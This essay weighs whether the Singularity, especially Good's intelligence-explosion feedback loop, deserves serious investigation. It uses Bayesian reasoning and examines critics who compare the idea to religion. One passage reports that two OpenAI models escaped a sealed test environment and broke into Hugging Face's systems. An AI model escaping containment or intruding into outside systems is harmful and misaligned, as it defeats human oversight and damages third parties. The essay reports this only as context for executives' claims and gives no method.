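# Should the Singularity Be Taken Seriously? How to Investigate the Claim Fairly

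## What the Singularity claim says and what it means to take it seriously

The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and changes the world faster than people can follow or foresee. Most of those who expect it think it would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up progress by building better AI systems. The idea is about sixty years old. For most of that time, interest in it was limited to a small number of mathematicians, novelists and futurists, and outsiders tended to regard it as science fiction. Then the people who build AI took it up. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), by August 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were both saying that the Singularity had begun, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was in its "foothills".

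Many people find the Singularity absurd, some of them for good reasons. The term has meant several different things from the start, so we have to say which claim we mean before anyone can check it.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The term "singularity" did not originally refer to intelligent machines, and neither did the older idea of runaway acceleration. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the older idea in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who started in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction and eventually predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

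In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

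The argument starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it gives no reason to think that anyone can build one. It also doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". If a machine can design a better machine once, it doesn't follow that the next round will bring as large a gain or take less time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the process has to repeat, and that a repeating process may explode, may only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, or may quickly fizzle out.

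Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, linked the name "singularity" to the idea of intelligence creating greater intelligence. He first did so in 1983, but people usually cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that once something smarter than people drives progress, that progress will include making still smarter things, on a still shorter timescale. He called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he thought science-fiction writers had already found themselves unable to imagine what lay past it. He described four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

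To his credit, Vinge also described what we would see if he were wrong. If the sceptics about machine minds were right, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and the runaway would never start. His signs that the Singularity is approaching are less useful. He expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. Both could easily happen with plenty of computers and no Singularity.

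The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He conceded that any single technology grows fast for a while and then levels off, following an S-curve. But he argued that each technology builds on the ones before it, so that a succession of ever steeper S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth. He called this the Law of Accelerating Returns. As Fisher and Severini describe it, Kurzweil extended the law back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when human and artificial intelligence would fuse. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that people would then multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold". This merger distinguishes Kurzweil's Singularity from Good's, in which machines surpass people.

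### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, sorted the resulting talk into three schools, which correspond roughly to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good.

Kurzweil's school holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore accelerates. The strong version is that it follows smooth curves, so people can predict when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than we can imagine. The strong version is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Good's school, in which Yudkowsky placed himself, holds that there is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that improves intelligence. The strong version is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

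Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of the three claims support one another, but the strong versions tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to make predictions about 2099, past the point where machines outthink people. That person denies both that the future is unpredictable and that the feedback loop would bend the curve. Asserting all three strong claims together is therefore contradictory. A critic who refutes Kurzweil's curves also still has to address Good's feedback loop.

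Of the three, the loop is the most open to investigation. An investigator can study the companies and laboratories that develop AI and measure whether research done by AI speeds up AI progress. General acceleration is too broad a claim. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years about whether history follows an exponential or the middle of an S-curve, and technology could keep accelerating without any machine ever overtaking a human researcher. Total unpredictability gives an investigator nothing to look for beforehand. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, notes that people now often use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion alone.

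In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, and simple arithmetic shows why the term fits. Suppose one generation of AI takes two years to build its successor, the successor takes one year to build the next, and the time keeps halving. Any number of generations then fits within four years. On paper, the number of generations goes to infinity at a definite date, though nothing physical does. If each generation instead takes longer than the last, the same loop slows down. Which of these happens depends on the ratio between one generation's build time and the next, which Good's argument doesn't provide.

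### July 2026, and what happens without definitions

Sam Altman told the *Relentless* podcast in late July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to the University of Sydney (2026), OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the break-in.

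Journalists had to guess what this meant, and their guesses differed. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) took it to mean that AI can now improve itself. *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) took it to mean that AI produces better results than humans do. A professor at the Technion in Israel told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have arrived, since AI models were solving mathematical problems that people could not. That is decent evidence of superhuman ability in one field, but hardly evidence that AI can improve itself.

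Altman's own writing doesn't settle the question. In a June 2025 blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", he had already declared that "the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). He described a transformation that unfolds gradually while each new capability becomes routine. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, people could treat any new capability as another sign that this transformation has arrived. That would make the claim hard to refute.

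In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complained that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. He tested three definitions himself and found that none had been met. He argued that technology has not outrun human control, because people can still switch it off and a person at OpenAI launched the exercise that led to the break-in. He also said that humans have clearly not merged with machines through brain implants. Good's definition, a machine far beyond any person, was not met either, because by his count current systems could do no more than two of ten tasks he had borrowed from an earlier bet about AI. He thinks superintelligence may come someday, but probably not this decade.

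His post opens with a weaker argument, that chief executives make outlandish claims as part of their job. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't affect what the evidence will show. He also never asks a central question, which is whether AI is speeding up AI research. So he has a good answer to Altman and Musk's claim that "we are in the Singularity", but says almost nothing about whether a feedback loop has begun.

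People can agree on how to test whether the singularity has begun and still disagree on the answer. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) interviewed two South African specialists who accepted the same test but reached different conclusions. People who share a test can still look for the fact they disagree about. Musk has not made that easier, because he gave people little to check. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he announced on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model or offering evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions.

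### A ladder of claims

It helps to break the Singularity into separate claims, from weak to strong, and to write beside each what would count for and against it.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists AI research | Researchers hand a large share of coding, experiments and analysis to AI systems | Researchers try the tools and give them up |
| AI measurably speeds it up | With similar staff and computing power, a company reaches set levels of capability sooner than its earlier trend implies | AI-written code piles up while capability improves at the old pace |
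| AI does it without people | An AI system designs, trains and tests a better successor, which does the same in turn | Improvement stalls whenever people stop choosing the questions and judging the results |
| Years of progress happen in months | On tests fixed beforehand, gains that used to take three years take six months | Companies automate the research, and the pace rises only modestly or falls back |
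| Society is transformed | Output, employment and scientific discovery change several times faster than in any earlier decade | AI races ahead in the laboratory while these statistics keep to their old course for years |

The weakest claim is true. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

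Speed is harder to establish, because code may not be what holds research up. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers or deciding which experiment to run, having much more code changes little. The natural measure is a multiplier on the pace of progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi relays an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that progress at the AI company Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

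The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes much of the confusion about research without people. Strictly, it means that AI designs and builds its own successors with no human involvement, but writers often use it for systems that do far less. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) distinguishes some of these cases in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people had designed and that it did not alter. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and some of the changes make it better at making further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train its underlying language model. All three systems improve themselves in some sense, but Klainerman argues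 that none comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

He compares the problem with the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components, but nobody has got them to sustain one another as a living cell does. The comparison fairly illustrates the distance between parts and a working whole, but it is weaker as a forecast, because AI companies already run the entire cycle from one model to the next, with people in it, while origin-of-life laboratories have no working equivalent. The open question for AI is how many of those people the cycle can do without. Axios noted that in August 2026 humans still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. *Beyond Human Intelligence*, a later article in Outlook India, also describes fully autonomous development of a successor as not yet achieved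 and not inevitable. As thezvi remarks, there is no single moment at which such a process starts, so it makes more sense to count the steps that still need a person than to wait for an announcement.

The ladder ranks the claims by strength, but they don't strictly depend on one another. A company might replace every human researcher with AI and find that the supply of computer chips sets the pace, so years of progress would still take years. Or AI might make research six times faster while people stay in charge of it.

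There is another gap between an intelligence explosion in the laboratory and a transformed society. Axios lists some of the steps in between: companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to build up expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems. Fisher and Severini add economists' argument that a sector where innovation is slow can hold back the others that depend on it. Marcus points out that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring again. This evidence is relevant to whether society would be transformed, but not to whether an explosion would occur in the laboratory.

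Enthusiasts point to AI-written code and talk about the end of the human era, while sceptics look at an economy that still seems normal and conclude that nothing unusual is happening inside AI companies. Neither inference holds without an argument for the steps in between.

### Dismissing, investigating, believing

Dismissal out of hand means rejecting a claim because of what it resembles or who holds it, without examining the argument or the evidence. Yudkowsky mocked this by describing someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article, misses all three theses, and concludes that some crazy nerds have a "geek religion". Whether a resemblance to religion counts as evidence is a separate question. Dismissal can be hard to identify from the outside. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity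 "made up". That sounds like dismissal, but we can't tell from a two-word quotation how much thought he gave the matter.

Someone who investigates the argument and the evidence may well end up a sceptic, as Klainerman did. His main objection is that present systems optimise for goals that people supply, and he sees no such goal that would have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects the major new ideas in AI to keep coming from humans for the foreseeable future. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, set out a sceptical case against recursive self-improvement in particular, after a long private debate with the blog's owner. Marcus tested the definitions. Any of the three may be mistaken, but they all examined the claim.

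The philosopher Margaret Boden goes further. Fisher and Severini place her among the "strong" sceptics, who think that meaningful long-term predictions about technology are impossible or not worth making. She too reaches her position by argument, but it is hard to use as a refutation, because "there will be no Singularity" is also a long-term prediction about technology.

Belief means thinking the claim is true, and people can also reach it without investigating. Accepting the claim because Altman runs OpenAI is the same mistake as rejecting it for that reason. Believers also differ in how much they claim. Vinge thought that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Fisher and Severini contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats radical transformation as likely but not guaranteed. The Week reports that in 2026 Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but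 also said that AI still could not keep learning. He compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

Taking the Singularity seriously means thinking that it is likely enough, and would matter enough, to be worth investigating. A doctor who orders a biopsy of a lump usually expects it to be harmless, and she stops if the result is clear. Similarly, someone can think the Singularity is unlikely, consider it well worth investigating carefully, and lose interest if they find nothing to support it.

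### Prior, likelihood ratio, reference class

As a Bayesian, Good thought of evidence as something that raises or lowers a probability one already holds, called the prior. He didn't believe in God but, according to Gizmodo, gave God's existence a small positive probability. If he had set it at exactly zero, no evidence could have changed his mind, not even an appearance by God. Likewise, no evidence can change the mind of someone who gives the Singularity a probability of zero or one.

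The likelihood ratio determines how an observation should change a prior. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The calculation is easiest when the prior is expressed as odds.

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A prior probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. An observation four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds to 4 to 49, or about 7.5%, which is a meaningful increase but still far from belief. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however impressive it looks. The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. The fact that AI writes most of the code at AI companies all but proves that AI assists AI research. But its ratio can't be far above 1 for the claim that years of progress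 will happen in months, because we would also expect AI to write that code if it were only a useful tool.

The prior usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that shows how often claims of a given kind come true. But every claim belongs to many classes. Someone who groups the intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new age might start at 1 in 1,000, while someone who groups it with ambitious engineering goals might start at 1 in 10. If both then see the same strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, they arrive at about 2% and about 69%. They could agree about every measurement and still be that far apart, only because they chose different reference classes.

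## Whether resemblance to religion is a reason to reject the claim

One reason to start as low as 1 in 1,000 is that the Singularity sounds like a religion. It has a day when everything changes, and in Kurzweil's version people live forever and the dead come back. The resemblance is real, and some of the people who have pointed it out know a great deal about religion or AI. It is less clear how much the resemblance helps to predict what machines will do.

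### The case for the comparison

John Horgan, a science journalist, has been calling the Singularity a cult for about fifteen years. By his own account, he was the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers. He described the summit as a revival meeting in *Singularity Schtick*, a later post for Scientific American. He also objected to a New York Times article that, as he read it, treated the believers' intelligence and success as a reason to take the idea seriously. He wrote that he knows intelligent and successful Catholics and Buddhists, and rightly pointed out that their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

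Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, stands by his old description of the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, but says he now takes it seriously "for two reasons: ChatGPT and Trump". ChatGPT surprised him, but his main worry is that some of the richest men in the world believe in the Singularity and have become close to an American president. He thinks they want money and power, as the robber barons did, and also to avoid death.

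Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has studied the parallels in detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) finds the same elements in the popular books of Kurzweil and of the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose ideas Kurzweil took up. In those books, the trouble with human life is that bodies learn slowly and die. The new world is cyberspace, which people enter by "uploading" their minds, or copying them into machines.

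*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds that even the order of events matches. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, technology first makes a paradise on Earth, and machines later replace biological life.

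Other writers sum up the resemblance in the nickname "rapture of the nerds", or "of the geeks". The Rapture, in popular evangelical belief, is the moment when Christ takes the faithful up to heaven. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* explains the nickname by the ancient wish to escape death. First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common* lists the shared features, including a specific moment of arrival and the hope of defeating death. Ronald Cole-Turner's scholarly work *The Singularity and the Rapture* compares transhumanist views of the future with popular Christian ones. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation reports the objection that the Singularity is "reheated millenarianism", meaning the old expectation that the present order will soon end and a perfect one begin.

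Some of the critics work in the field. In *Future of AI 5*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence described a faith he called "Singularism", with a day of judgment, a heaven of immortal life and galactic inheritance, a hell with killer robots, and a chosen few. He suspected that it appeals to people who have given up religion without coming to terms with death.

### From resemblance to falsehood

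None of this yet says that the Singularity won't happen. To get there, a sceptic needs an inference along these lines:

1. The Singularity involves transcendence, doom and an elect.
2. Doctrines that involve those things have turned out to be false.
3. So the Singularity is false, or at least very unlikely.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci comes close to arguing that resemblance to religion is a reason to reject the claim. He writes that the religious connections "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies", and asks why anyone should believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He doesn't go that far in his 2010 article. He says there that the promises matter for public debate "whether or not they are plausible", so anyone who cites that article as a refutation is crediting him with an argument he doesn't attempt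 in it.

The first step is true of some versions of the Singularity and not of others. The table puts Geraci's parallels beside Good's feedback loop.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die | Nothing in particular |
| What comes next | God's purified kingdom | A virtual world of machines and uploaded minds | Much faster progress, for good or ill |
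| What happens to people | They receive glorified bodies | They upload their minds | The loop doesn't settle this |
| Why it happens | God has ordained it | Evolution and exponential trends make it inevitable | Each improvement leads to enough further improvement |
| When | Soon | Within decades | The loop gives no date |

The last column contains little that resembles religion, and the closest thing is Good's word "unquestionably". The claim also has no obvious counterpart to the elect. In the Rapture, people's fates depend on what they believe, whereas an intelligence explosion would happen to skeptics like Horgan as well as believers like Kurzweil.

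It matters which column a sceptic is rejecting, because every added detail makes a prediction less likely. The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. When Horgan asked about his chances of becoming a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky asked why Horgan had added the cyborg. Suppose someone gives the feedback loop a 10% chance, mind uploading a 10% chance if the loop happens, and recreating the dead a 10% chance if people upload their minds. They should then give all three together a 0.1% chance. This person can find Kurzweil's heaven absurd and still have good reason to investigate the loop.

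The second step depends on a count of failed prophecies, but it also matters why they failed. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, founded in 1919 in Bedford, England, whose members believed that their leader was the daughter of God and that their neighbourhood was the original site of the Garden of Eden. They waited there for Jesus to return, and the last of them died in 2012. The society also claimed to cure all illness with tap water infused with a square of linen that the leader had breathed on. We can doubt the cure without surveying millenarian movements, because there is no way for breath on linen to heal anything.

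The trouble with the third step is that resemblance to religion counts against a claim only to the extent that the shared feature is linked to being false. If prophecies fail because they rest on revelation, an equally grand claim that rests on something else need not fail too. Nuclear war would also end the world as we know it, suddenly and by fire from the sky, but people don't conclude from this resemblance that the missiles won't work.

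### The charge of faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute ask what belief in the Singularity is based on. This is a better approach than pointing to themes the belief shares with religion.

The Bringsjords classify the claim that the Singularity will arrive within a century as "weighty-and-unseen", meaning that it asserts a profound being or event that nobody can yet see. In their framework, people can believe such a claim on three bases. A rationalist requires a deductive proof or argument, an empiricist requires direct perception of the being or event, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. The Bringsjords hold that the abstract arguments for the Singularity fail, and that what we can perceive counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer that tries to converse.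 That leaves only faith, and they think a belief held on faith is "not to be taken seriously" in science.

This is a fair demand for evidence, and it isn't dismissal out of hand, since they set out to refute the arguments. But the standard is odd, because nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened, and hardly anything outside mathematics has a proof. Most sensible expectations, such as how bad next winter's flu will be or how long a bridge will last, rest on partial evidence and would fail both tests in their strict form. The framework does allow for weaker standards, and a moderate rationalist, for instance, needs only an "evident" argument. But then the claim has to be judged by how good the argument is, and the comparison with religion doesn't help with that.

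The charge also applies only to people who believe in the Singularity. Someone who gives it a 10% chance and wants to check isn't taking it on faith.

The toddler has aged worst. The Bringsjords wrote in the early 2010s, when it was true that machines were hopeless at conversation. Today's language models converse fluently. If the old failure was evidence against the Singularity, the new success has to be evidence for it, because of a rule of probability. Write S for the Singularity and E for machines mastering language:

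P(S) = P(S | E) × P(E) + P(S | not E) × P(not E)

The claim's probability before a result is known is an average of what it would be after each possible result. If one result would lower it, the other must raise it. The increase may be small, as it is with AI-written code, but it can't be zero for anyone who counted the toddler example as evidence against the claim.

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* ran into the same difficulty. It called the Singularity a faith partly because AI was producing only specialised systems. IBM's Watson could win at the quiz show Jeopardy! but couldn't play chess, and Ramez Naam told the magazine that the field wasn't trending towards general AI at all. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but single models now write software, work on mathematics and hold conversations. Naam is still sceptical, but he now gives other reasons.

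### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and the theory sounded enough like Genesis to make some physicists uneasy. Neither fact was evidence about whether the universe had once been hot and dense. The discovery of faint microwave radiation left over from that early state persuaded most astronomers.

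Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", and that this never works. What an AI could do to improve itself depends on facts about algorithms. Some people will be escapists whatever those facts are, so finding escapists among the believers is only weak evidence against the claim.

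Origins and motives do carry information about how far to trust a witness, so "never" is too strong. But if a man would announce the Singularity whether or not it was coming, his announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and we should ignore it. Our estimate of the Singularity's probability should then be what it was before he spoke, not lower.

Wishful thinking is the motive critics mention most. According to Scientific American, Kurzweil means to live for hundreds of years and to bring back his father. That is a good reason to discount his confidence and to examine closely which trends he chose to plot. Wishful thinking explains much less about Yudkowsky, who expects things to go badly unless people do a lot of difficult work first. A critic can answer that dread is attractive too, and Geraci and Robinson report the anthropologist Beth Singler's argument that anxiety underlies both the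 hope and the despair. She may be right about the psychology, but if one motive explains opposite expectations, we can't use it to determine which expectation is mistaken.

Group pressure affects how we should count believers. Suppose ten experts reach the same conclusion independently, and each one's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. Their combined ratio is 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of them got the idea from the tenth, the combined ratio is still 2. In a small community whose members read the same books and go to the same parties, the true figure will be much nearer to 2. The same applies to Horgan's Catholics and Buddhists.

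Another resemblance is that the predicted dates keep moving. Popular Science reports that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years off. Such misses are strong evidence against the method that produced the dates, but not against the feedback loop, which doesn't imply any date. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new. A revision is suspicious when the forecaster can't say which observation caused it, or when the date always slips by about as many years as have passed.

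The worst sign is a claim that no observation could refute, especially if observations could once have refuted it. In *Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable*, Yudkowsky argues that scriptures originally made plain statements about history and nature, and that believers declared the doctrine immune to disproof only after the evidence had gone against it. An investigator can watch for the same retreat in claims about the Singularity, as when someone who once predicted machines that outdo every scientist now says that the Singularity is a gradual change already under way.

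### Mechanism, test and the missing salvation

Defenders of the singularity claim have answered the Rapture comparison for years, as Steven Kaas did in "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". They argue that the claim describes a physical mechanism, that it can be tested, and that in some versions of it nobody is saved.

The mechanism is the strongest of these. Building AI systems is intellectual work, AI systems already do part of it, and doing more of it would require nothing supernatural. This separates the claim from the Panacea Society's linen, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is powerful enough. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also had mechanisms, often ingenious ones, and all of them failed. Geraci grants a version of this reply when he says that an argument from measurable technical progress is at least more promising than one from a vision in the night. He then objects that such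 extrapolations ignore surprises and economic limits, and that nothing grows exponentially for long. These are legitimate objections to the mechanism, and they don't depend on the claim's resemblance to religion.

Testability is a weaker reply than it looks, because religious claims can be testable too. The Panacea Society sent free linen squares to thousands of people around the world and asked only that they report back. In principle this was a trial, though it had no comparison group. The society also believed that a sealed box of prophecies held the secret of eternal peace, but this belief went untested because the bishops of England never gathered to open the box, as the society wanted. Testability makes a claim worth checking but gives no indication of what the check will find.

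The reply about salvation is correct but limited. Yudkowsky told Horgan that it is false to tell people they are on a default path to wonderful times. He also expects no merger of people and machines, and thinks nobody can predict the singularity's date by drawing a graph. But the Book of Revelation also describes catastrophe, so a version that replaces paradise with doom still looks religious to someone like Lawrence, who had already equated killer robots with hell. The least religious versions are mundane, such as the claim that a company's AI systems will cut the time between two levels of capability from three years to six months. That claim describes an intelligence explosion without anything resembling heaven or hell.

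### How far resemblance can move a probability

This suggests that resemblance to religion is only a weak reason to reject the claim. The following worked example uses invented numbers to illustrate how weak.

Suppose the claim has a 10% chance of being true before we consider its resemblance to religion. Suppose also that 60% of true claims of this kind have religious features, because people tend to talk about any enormous change in religious terms, and that 90% of false ones do, because they depend more on emotional appeal. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true, and 60 of those would have religious features. Of the 900 false claims, 810 would have them. So 60 of the 870 claims with religious features would be true, which means the resemblance lowers the chance that the claim is true from 10% to about 7%.

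The resemblance is evidence against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or two thirds, so it lowers the probability from 10% to 7%. Anyone who thought a 10% chance was worth investigating would still want to investigate at 7%.

Many people who make the comparison seem to want it to lower the probability much further, until the claim is a joke. Suppose "a joke" means 0.1%. Odds of 1 to 9 would have to become 1 to 999, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.009. If 90% of false claims have religious features, then only about 0.8% of true ones could have them. If people correctly foresaw a thousand world-changing technologies, they would use religious language about only eight, which is very hard to believe. The atomic bomb worked, even though the physicists who built it named its first test Trinity and their director, Robert Oppenheimer, later said the test had made him think of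 a line from Hindu scripture.

After the first resemblance to religion, further ones add little to the case against the claim, because they tend to occur together. A writer who promises eternal life will almost certainly also have a complaint about bodies and a better world in mind, since these are parts of one idea. A sceptic might give each of twelve resemblances a ratio of two thirds, multiply them to get less than 0.009, and conclude that the claim isn't worth taking seriously. The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the resemblances are independent.

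People can also easily count the resemblance twice. If someone starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 because they class the Singularity with failed prophecies, that estimate already includes the resemblance to religion. They can't then lower it further because uploaded minds resemble angels.

The 60% and the 90% are debatable, and readers can substitute their own estimates. The exercise requires estimating the first number, the chance that a true claim would look like this, which comparisons to cults leave out.

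### Believers who have earned the label

For some people, the comparison to religion is fair. Geraci reports that Kurzweil described his work as a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion, and he credits Kurzweil and similar writers with being honest about it. Geraci also reads Kurzweil's film of *The Singularity Is Near* as evangelism. Kurzweil and a physician, Terry Grossman, founded a company that sells longevity supplements, so Kurzweil has had a commercial interest in people expecting to live a very long time. In Scientific American, Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own message, but offered no evidence that he didn't, and Kurzweil's sincerity doesn't affect whether the supplements are worth buying.

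A stranger case comes from LessWrong, the internet forum that Yudkowsky founded, whose community also produced the careful answer to Horgan. In 2010 a member posted a thought experiment, known as Roko's Basilisk, in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. According to *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the post caused uproar and anxiety on the forum, and its argument draws on older religious ones. The title refers to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because of what unbelievers stand to lose. In the Basilisk, a person's fate depends on service to the cause, so this version of the singularity does divide people into the elect and the damned.

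Relying on a promised rescue also deserves the charge of resembling religion. Horgan quotes Sam Altman as saying that climate change "will not be particularly difficult" to address once there is a really powerful superintelligence. He may be right, but the claim depends on that superintelligence being built, and someone who planned around it would be acting much like a man who stops repairing his roof because the Second Coming is near. Horgan's wider complaint, that the Singularity draws effort away from present problems, is about priorities and not about truth. Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived deserves the same charge, because he gave the public nothing but his word.

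The right response to all of these is to stop counting people's convictions and reactions as evidence, including Kurzweil's certainty and the alarm on the forum. The case for the feedback loop does not change, because none of its steps depended on them.

### Explaining away the sceptics

Proponents also take a shortcut when they explain criticism by the critics' faults or motives instead of answering it. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, an article on the Singularity Weblog, attributes the religious comparison to the critics' "intellectual poverty" and calls the Singularity an ideology "based wholly on logic and rationality". A politer version is that sceptics fear being replaced, or that a professor loses standing by discussing something out of science fiction.

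Some sceptics probably are afraid, and some do worry about their standing. The same test applies to them. Suppose, again for illustration, that a true claim of this kind has an 80% chance of meeting scorn from frightened or status-conscious people, and a false one a 90% chance. Meeting such scorn would then lower a prior of 10% to 9%. The scorn is very weak evidence, and it counts slightly against the proponents. Respectable people once laughed at a great many wrong ideas as well as some that turned out to be right.

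Yudkowsky gave Horgan the example of Mormons, who learn that a burning sensation in the heart will show them the truth of the Book of Mormon. Some people who have been told to expect a sensation will feel one even if the book is false, so the feeling can't support a claim that was very improbable to begin with. Believers in the Singularity can apply the same reasoning to their own awe at a new AI model, because someone who has spent years expecting a machine that changes the world will feel awe at any sufficiently impressive demonstration.

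The computer scientist Scott Aaronson handles his own bias better than most people on either side. In *The Singularity Is Far* he explains his doubts, which owe much to his pessimism about human stupidity, and admits that his emotions and experiences colour his view just as Kurzweil's do for Kurzweil. He concludes that people have a duty to give reasons that others can refute, rather than that everyone is equally right.

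### Signs of judging the believers

Critics can easily drift from judging a claim to judging the people who hold it. One sign of this is that their evidence is biographical. Horgan's 2025 essay touches on Musk's children, Kurzweil's fear of death and the billionaires' wish for more of everything. It is interesting about power, and Horgan also argues that science has stalled on cancer, mental illness and the nature of the mind. But he doesn't discuss whether AI can speed up AI research, and stalled progress on schizophrenia is little evidence either way.

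Another trace is the treatment of one believer as representative of all of them. Horgan, to his credit, admits that his first interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. When he asked years later how the two differed, Yudkowsky gave him a list of eleven items. An investigator who refutes Kurzweil and considers the work finished is making the same assumption.

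Readers can test whether they are judging the claim or the speaker by imagining that the same claim came from a committee of chip engineers in a technical report. If it then seems more worth checking, their earlier judgement was about the speaker. People who believe the claim because Altman does can apply the same test by imagining that they heard it from a street preacher.

The last sign is that a person can't say what evidence to look for. Yudkowsky told Horgan that many people think it rational to disbelieve in closet goblins because the belief is childish and held by stupid people. He said the rational thing is to look in the closet and believe in goblins only if there are any. A sceptic or believer who is judging the claim can say what AI companies would be reporting by now if he or she were wrong about the feedback loop.

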